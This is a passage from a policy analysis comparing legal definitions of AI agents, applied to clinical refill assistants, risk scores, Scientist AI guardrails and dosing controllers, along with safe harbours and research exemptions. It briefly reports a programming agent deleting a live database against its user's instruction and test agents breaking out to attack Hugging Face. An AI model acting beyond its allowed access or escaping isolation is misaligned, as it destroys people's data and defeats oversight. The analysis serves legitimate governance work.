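If the last line displayed the best step instead of carrying it out, this would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The predictor is the same in both versions. It has no memory, but the scaffold keeps the record and supplies it with each question. The predictor has no goal either, because the programmer wrote the goal into the question.

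The question is also badly written, because it asks whether the patient will have the drug by Friday but not whether the drug is safe for that patient. Sending the order immediately will probably get the highest score, so the program may never check the kidney test. An honest and accurate predictor could therefore be part of a harmful agent.

In LawZero's design, separate code would handle actions such as searching or using tools. Auditors could read that code, and the predictor would act as its guardrail. LawZero is also researching agents built on the predictor. Even its finished product might therefore be non-agentic only at its core.

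### Three senses of "non-agentic"

A vendor who describes a product as non-agentic could mean three different things:

- **Training:** the developer never rewarded the model for bringing about outcomes in the world.
- **Interface:** the system can return information but has no means of carrying out an action.
- **Use:** people treat its output as information and decide for themselves what to do.

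A system can be non-agentic in one sense and not in another:

| System | Training | Interface | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A on an ordinary chatbot model | No, because developers rewarded answers that people approved of | Yes | Yes, if clinicians judge the answers for themselves |
| Scientist AI answering a researcher's question | Yes, if the design works as intended | Yes | Yes, if the researcher judges the answer |
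| The same predictor in the loop above | Yes, if the design works as intended | No | No |
| SCHUFA's credit score | Probably | Yes | No, where lenders follow it almost automatically |

The interface is the easiest of the three to inspect. An inspector can check whether the refill assistant has a password to the ordering system, try to send an order through it, and read the scaffold's code. The inspector has to run these checks at the clinic, because a developer whose model returns only text cannot stop a customer from connecting that text to other software. The result holds only until somebody changes the connections.

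Timing records and planted errors, which can expose nominal approval, also let an inspector partly check how people use a system. But the inspector would miss any use that leaves no record, such as an employee copying answers into a private program that acts on them.

Training is the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that consequence-invariant training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from the model's answers to questions alone. An inspector would need the developer's training code, data and records of how it chose between versions of the model. A clinic that bought the assistant from a vendor would have none of these, and a developer that released a model for download might not have published them. Even complete records would show only how the developer made the model, and the clinic could still run the model in a loop.

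## Which non-agentic designs stay lawful under each definition?

If a regulator of medicine or lending banned AI agents or required a licence for them, developers whose systems only answer, predict or explain would expect to be exempt, but several plausible definitions of "agent" would cover their products too. *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) reports that the state's legislature has already approved more than 20 AI bills that would restrict particular sectors instead of regulating the technology broadly.

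### Five ways to draw the line

A legislator could choose any of these tests:

- Level cap: the law bans systems at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user can only watch the agent and stop it.
- Structural test: the law bans any system that runs a model in an execution loop with tools.
- Permission test: the law bans any system that can change something outside itself without a person approving that change.
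- Protected-decision test: the law bans any system whose output settles a listed decision, such as a prescription or a loan, without real human review.
- Capability test: the law bans systems that are able to do certain things, whether or not anyone lets them.

The structural test comes from Osmond and Jego, who say autonomy is not a matter of degree. But the definition they propose in *Mind the Gap* describes a system that carries out multi-step actions through tools "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and "minimal" is a matter of degree. The comparison below therefore uses only the loop and the tools.

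The permission test has to depend on what the software allows, because an agent may ignore an instruction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a 2025 case in which a programming agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Its user had told it not to proceed without human approval, but nothing in the software stopped it from acting alone.

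### Aguirre's capability test

The most developed capability test is in *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He wants to prevent systems that nobody could control, and he locates the danger in a combination of three properties:

- Autonomy: the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
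- Generality: it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones for which nobody specifically trained it.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts on the tasks it does best.

A trading bot has strong autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has strong intelligence, but both are narrow. The requirements increase with the number of strong properties:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
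|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and controls such as an off switch that nobody can remove |

Aguirre would also ban any model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations or run at more than 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits. A model above either limit would be unlawful even if it only answered questions.

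Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability. This liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any responsible firm. The developer of a system that lacked one of the properties could qualify for ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, lists the systems that would remain available, including narrow systems, general and intelligent "oracles" that stay passive, and combinations of components that people can monitor and understand. Aguirre calls all of these "Tool AI" but adds that a tool is not necessarily safe, giving a chainsaw as an example.

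LawZero defines agency by intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and would classify some designs differently than Aguirre would. A chess program pursues a goal, which counts toward agency under LawZero's definition, but Aguirre would regulate it lightly because it is narrow. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, but it would have two of Aguirre's three properties, generality and intelligence.

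The definition of autonomy causes the most trouble for non-agentic designs because it covers what someone could easily make a system do, rather than what a given deployment permits it to do. Aguirre cited GPT-4, from 2023, as an example of a general system without strong autonomy. Today's leading models are harder to classify that way, because a short loop can turn a chatbot built on one into an agent. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

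### Six designs under the five tests

The entries in this table are the author's analysis, because no court or regulator has applied these tests to these designs. Under the capability test, a system counts as banned if it has all three of Aguirre's properties, although he would allow such a system under very strict conditions. An asterisk marks an entry that someone could reasonably dispute.

| Design | Level cap | Structural test | Permission test | Protected-decision test | Capability test |
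|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answerer (configuration A) | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful* | Banned on a leading general model* |
| Read-only research assistant that searches in a loop | Banned unless it consults its user* | Banned | Lawful* | Lawful* | Banned on a leading general model* |
| Risk score | Lawful* | Lawful | Lawful* | Banned if people follow it almost automatically* | Lawful |
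| Drafting assistant (configuration B) | Lawful | Lawful with one tool call* | Lawful | Lawful if the review is real* | Banned on a leading general model* |
| Scientist AI that vets an agent's actions | Banned* | Lawful by itself* | Lawful if a person decides blocked cases* | Lawful if a person decides blocked cases* | Banned if general* |
| Dosing controller | Banned | Banned* | Banned* | Banned* | Lawful |

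### Designs that only inform people

The question-answerer is least likely to stay lawful under Aguirre's definition, which was meant to permit it. If a clinic runs configuration A on a leading general model, the system is general and expert, and a programmer could easily give it tools. On a strict reading, it therefore has all three properties in the definition, as does the drafting assistant on the same model. The clinic could reply that its system has no tools and that staff cannot add any. Accepting that reply makes sense in a sectoral law, which regulates what clinics use, but it turns the capability test into something close to a permission test.

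Under the protected-decision test, the question-answerer is lawful as long as clinicians weigh its answers. A clinician who asked it for every dose and always prescribed the answer would be in a similar position to a lender that automatically follows a credit score. The form of the answer could matter too, because California's definition of an automated decision system includes the term "simplified output", which fits a single recommended dose better than two pages of evidence.

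The structural test wrongly bans the read-only research assistant, which cannot alter a record or order a drug. Suppose a doctor asks which blood pressure drugs are safest for patients with failing kidneys. The assistant searches medical journals forty times, choosing each search after reading the last result, and returns a summary. The test bans it because it has a loop and a tool. The vendor could comply by making the doctor press a key before each search, which would break the loop without protecting any patient. SB 1106, the failed California bill, would probably also have classed a version that searched the web as agentic AI.

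Under the level cap, the same assistant is unlawful if it writes the whole report alone, because its user only observes. It moves to level 3 if it stops to ask the doctor which patients the report should cover. A vendor could therefore make it lawful by adding one question, whether or not the question is useful.

The permission test suits this assistant better, but a search can still cause harm. A query that contains a patient's name and diagnosis sends private data to the search company. A legislator could treat that as a change outside the system, or leave it to privacy law. The protected-decision test covers the assistant only if doctors treat its summaries as prescriptions, which they are less likely to do with them than with a one-line answer.

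The risk score has no loop, no tools and no general ability, so the structural and capability tests don't cover it. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score can still be unlawful under the protected-decision test when lenders almost always follow it. This is reasonable, because applicants who are refused a loan are no better off when the software that led to the refusal is non-agentic.

The score's other two contested entries depend on what counts as part of the system. If a lender's software scores each application as it arrives, no user takes part, much as with the calculator that runs all day in the background. The level cap would cover that arrangement if officials treated the scoring software as an agent. If the lender also sends refusal letters automatically, the score and letter software together change something without approval. The combined system therefore fails the permission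 test, but the agency that supplied the score would still pass.

A small improvement to the drafting assistant can make it unlawful under the structural test. Configuration B makes one tool call to fill in an order, so it has no loop. If it first looked up the patient's allergies and used the result to choose the next lookup, it would need a loop, and the test would prohibit it even though a clinician would still sign every order and the drafts would probably be better. Both versions would be lawful under the protected-decision test if the clinician reviews the draft, and neither would be if the signature is a formality.

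### Designs that act within limits

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail can block an agent's action without anyone's approval, so the level cap would seem to ban it if no clinician takes part. But Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another AI agent, so a vendor could argue that the guardrail is at level 1 because it acts only when the agent submits an action for checking. A law meant to keep people in charge should not allow that argument.

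The guardrail passes the structural test if an inspector examines it separately from the agent, since it answers one question about each action. But it works inside the agent's loop, and an inspector who treated the two as one system would ban both. The clinic would then lose the safer version of the product along with the more dangerous one.

Under the permission test, a legislator has to decide whether blocking an order counts as a change. When the guardrail blocks a refill, nothing leaves the clinic, but the patient may run out of medicine. The legislator faces the same issue under the protected-decision test, because refusing treatment is also a decision about treatment.

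Wrongful blocks could be common because Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail to be cautious. Suppose two explanations of a patient's symptoms are equally likely, and a drug has a 10% chance of causing harm under one and none under the other. The guardrail would average the two, estimate the risk at 5%, and block the order if its threshold were 3%. If that estimate is right, 95% of such orders would have been harmless. A rule that sent every blocked order to a clinician within a day would keep the benefit of the check and leave the final decision to a person.

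Under the capability test, whether the guardrail is lawful depends on how general it is. A version limited to drug safety would be lawful because it is narrow, but one that could answer questions on any subject would not, because it would be intelligent, general and easy to put in a loop. The narrow version may also be closer to existing technology. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on short theories about particular domains, and that nobody has shown how to scale them.

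A narrow optimiser is software that looks for the setting that best meets one fixed target. One example is a dosing controller that reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. The controller has little in common with a general assistant, but it exceeds the level cap because it acts all day without approval. It also measures, acts and measures again, which looks like an execution loop. A thermostat does the same, so a legislator would probably want to limit the structural test to certain types of model. A test limited to language models would not cover the controller, but it would soon be out of date.

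If the permission and protected-decision tests require a person to approve each dose, they ban the controller, and that requirement would be unreasonable overnight. They allow the controller if a clinician can approve a range in advance and the pump enforces it. But the refill assistant's vendor would ask for the same treatment. If the law allowed this, configuration D could send any order within a range that a clinician had approved months earlier. The law would therefore have to specify how narrow an advance approval must be.

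There are good arguments for letting the controller act. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents might be safe if their limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small, and they suggest restricting such agents to actions in their own field. Zheng and colleagues write that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. But their table lets the simplest systems act only when a person calls on them, so a basic dosing controller could not run through the night.

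### Powerful systems that a level cap leaves lawful

Suppose a hospital chain uses configuration C for 10,000 patients. The assistant reads the records, chooses the doses and prepares the orders, and a clinician approves each order in two seconds. Feng and colleagues' scale puts this at level 4 because the user is an approver, so a ban on level 5 would allow it. The same ban would prohibit a read-only assistant that writes a literature review without asking anyone a question.

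Lowering the cap to ban level 4 as well would prohibit the hospital chain's system, but also a version of C whose reviewers are careful and have enough time. No cap can separate the two, because the level describes the role the design gives the user, not how attentive the user is.

The hospital chain's system also passes the permission test, because a person approves every order. The structural test bans it because it has a loop, regardless of how well the orders are reviewed. Only the protected-decision test depends on whether the clinician actually reviewed the order, and the regulator can apply it that way only with evidence, such as whether clinicians caught planted errors.

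### What the line does to the value of non-agentic research

Some people fund non-agentic research as a hedge. If agents prove too dangerous, or governments ban them, hospitals and laboratories could still use capable AI that leaves the actions to people. The hedge is useful in a given sector only if the law restricts agents but permits non-agentic systems.

A broad line can fail the second condition. LawZero expects Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses in fields such as medicine. A useful version would probably need to search the literature repeatedly, and the structural test would ban it for that. A strict capability test would ban even a version that only answers questions. The sector's own safety rule would then ban a substitute that funders had paid for.

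A narrow rule, such as a ban on level 5, leaves the non-agentic substitute lawful but gives clinics little reason to buy it. If the substitute suggests 300 refills a day and each takes a minute to carry out, a clinician spends five hours on them. Configuration C, which the ban also permits, reduces this to ten minutes if each approval takes two seconds. Most clinics would therefore buy C, which its vendor could call an assistant, and honest developers of systems that leave the work to people would have to compete with it.

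The permission test avoids some of this conflict. It leaves the question-answerer, the researcher and the drafting assistant lawful, and it removes D and E from the market. It doesn't prevent nominal approval, so it wouldn't create much demand for designs that inform people unless it were combined with a check on reviewers.

Guardrails are part of the research on alternatives to agents, but they are also added to agents, so the law affects them differently. A guardrail has nothing to check in a sector that bans all agents, but every agent needs one in a sector that licenses agents on the condition that an independent system vets their actions. Someone who funds Scientist AI as a guardrail should therefore prefer a licence to a ban, while someone who funds it as a replacement for agents might prefer the ban. LawZero pursues both uses. An exemption for its predictor should not automatically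 extend to agents built on it.

The cost of a licence matters most to small developers. LawZero had 15 staff in June 2025, and Bengio expected its first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A Gates Foundation grant later helped raise the total to over $35 million, according to LawZero. LawZero should be able to afford audits with the C$300 million from Canada and Germany, but a university group with a similar design would have no such support.

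If a sectoral rule barred clinics from using a design, developers could still build and study it, and governments might still want it as protection against much more powerful systems. The rule would mainly affect whether the design earns money and whether anyone learns how it performs in ordinary work.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour spares a firm from a duty or a heavier form of liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Aguirre proposes several, for systems that are weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe, or trained and run with little computing power. A developer would normally have to submit a safety case to an agency or an agency-approved auditor.

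The safe harbour for weak systems would be a mistake in most sectoral laws. Aguirre defines weak as roughly below expert level at the system's intended tasks. That makes sense if the danger is an AI system that outwits people, but in a clinic, a refill assistant is more dangerous if it prescribes worse than a doctor. A vendor could also qualify by submitting a deliberately poor version for testing and improving it later.

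The narrow harbour suits the dosing controller. But a vendor could divide a general agent into small products like Drexler's services and claim the harbour for each, and a clinic that connected them could end up with most of configuration E. A regulator could limit this abuse by assessing connected products as one system. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AIs could collude.

Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems covers only those that would remain largely unable to act even after modest modification. Almost no general chatbot could meet that condition. If a legislator dropped it, any developer of a downloadable model could claim that the model was passive and leave customers to add the agent loop. A sectoral law would do better to apply the safe harbour to the clinic's installed system and withdraw it when someone connects a tool that can act.

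Computing power is easier to check, since a developer would only need to provide credible estimates. Aguirre would set the limit at no more than a tenth of his caps, which for training means at most 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. This limit may help distinguish the most advanced models from the rest, but it is of little use for judging the risk in prescribing, because a small model with access to the ordering system can order the wrong drug.

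A safe harbour for demonstrably safe systems would be the hardest to abuse if the proof were real. Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. An engineer might be able to supply both for an insulin pump with a fixed maximum dose, but nobody can yet do so for the behaviour of a general model. Mathematical proof already works for short programs and simple properties, so a vendor could try to prove that the ordering software never releases an unsigned order. That would not prove that the clinician paid attention when signing, and a vendor could still look for a lenient auditor unless the regulator chose the auditor.

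### Exemptions for research and for read-only systems

Without a research exemption, a sector's regulators could not find out whether a banned design is safer than the rules imply. A hospital chain could abuse the exemption by enrolling every patient in a "study" that never ends. Limits on the number of patients and the duration would prevent that, and Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which requires monthly reports, is a workable model.

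An exemption for anything inside a laboratory would be riskier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so an exemption based only on the purpose of the work would have covered them. A regulator could require developers to isolate the system, have outsiders try to break the isolation, and report any escape. A predictor that returns only probabilities would need fewer of these precautions than an agent with internet access, but it would need them once the developer began testing it in a loop.

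An exemption for read-only systems would correct the structural test's worst error and let the research assistant run any number of searches. The exemption would have to define reading carefully, because some websites treat opening a link as consent. An assistant that opens links while reading an email could confirm an appointment or cancel an order. The exemption could require a fixed list of sources and a technical block on everything else, and forbid patients' names in outside searches.

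A vendor could also split the product in two. The exempt, read-only assistant would write a report with a line recommending an order, and a separate, simple program would copy that line into the ordering system. Neither half would look like an agent on its own. To close this gap, the exemption would have to end whenever software acts on the assistant's output without a person's approval, even if another company supplied that software. An inspector could test for such software by placing a recommendation for a fictitious patient in a report and checking whether an order appeared.
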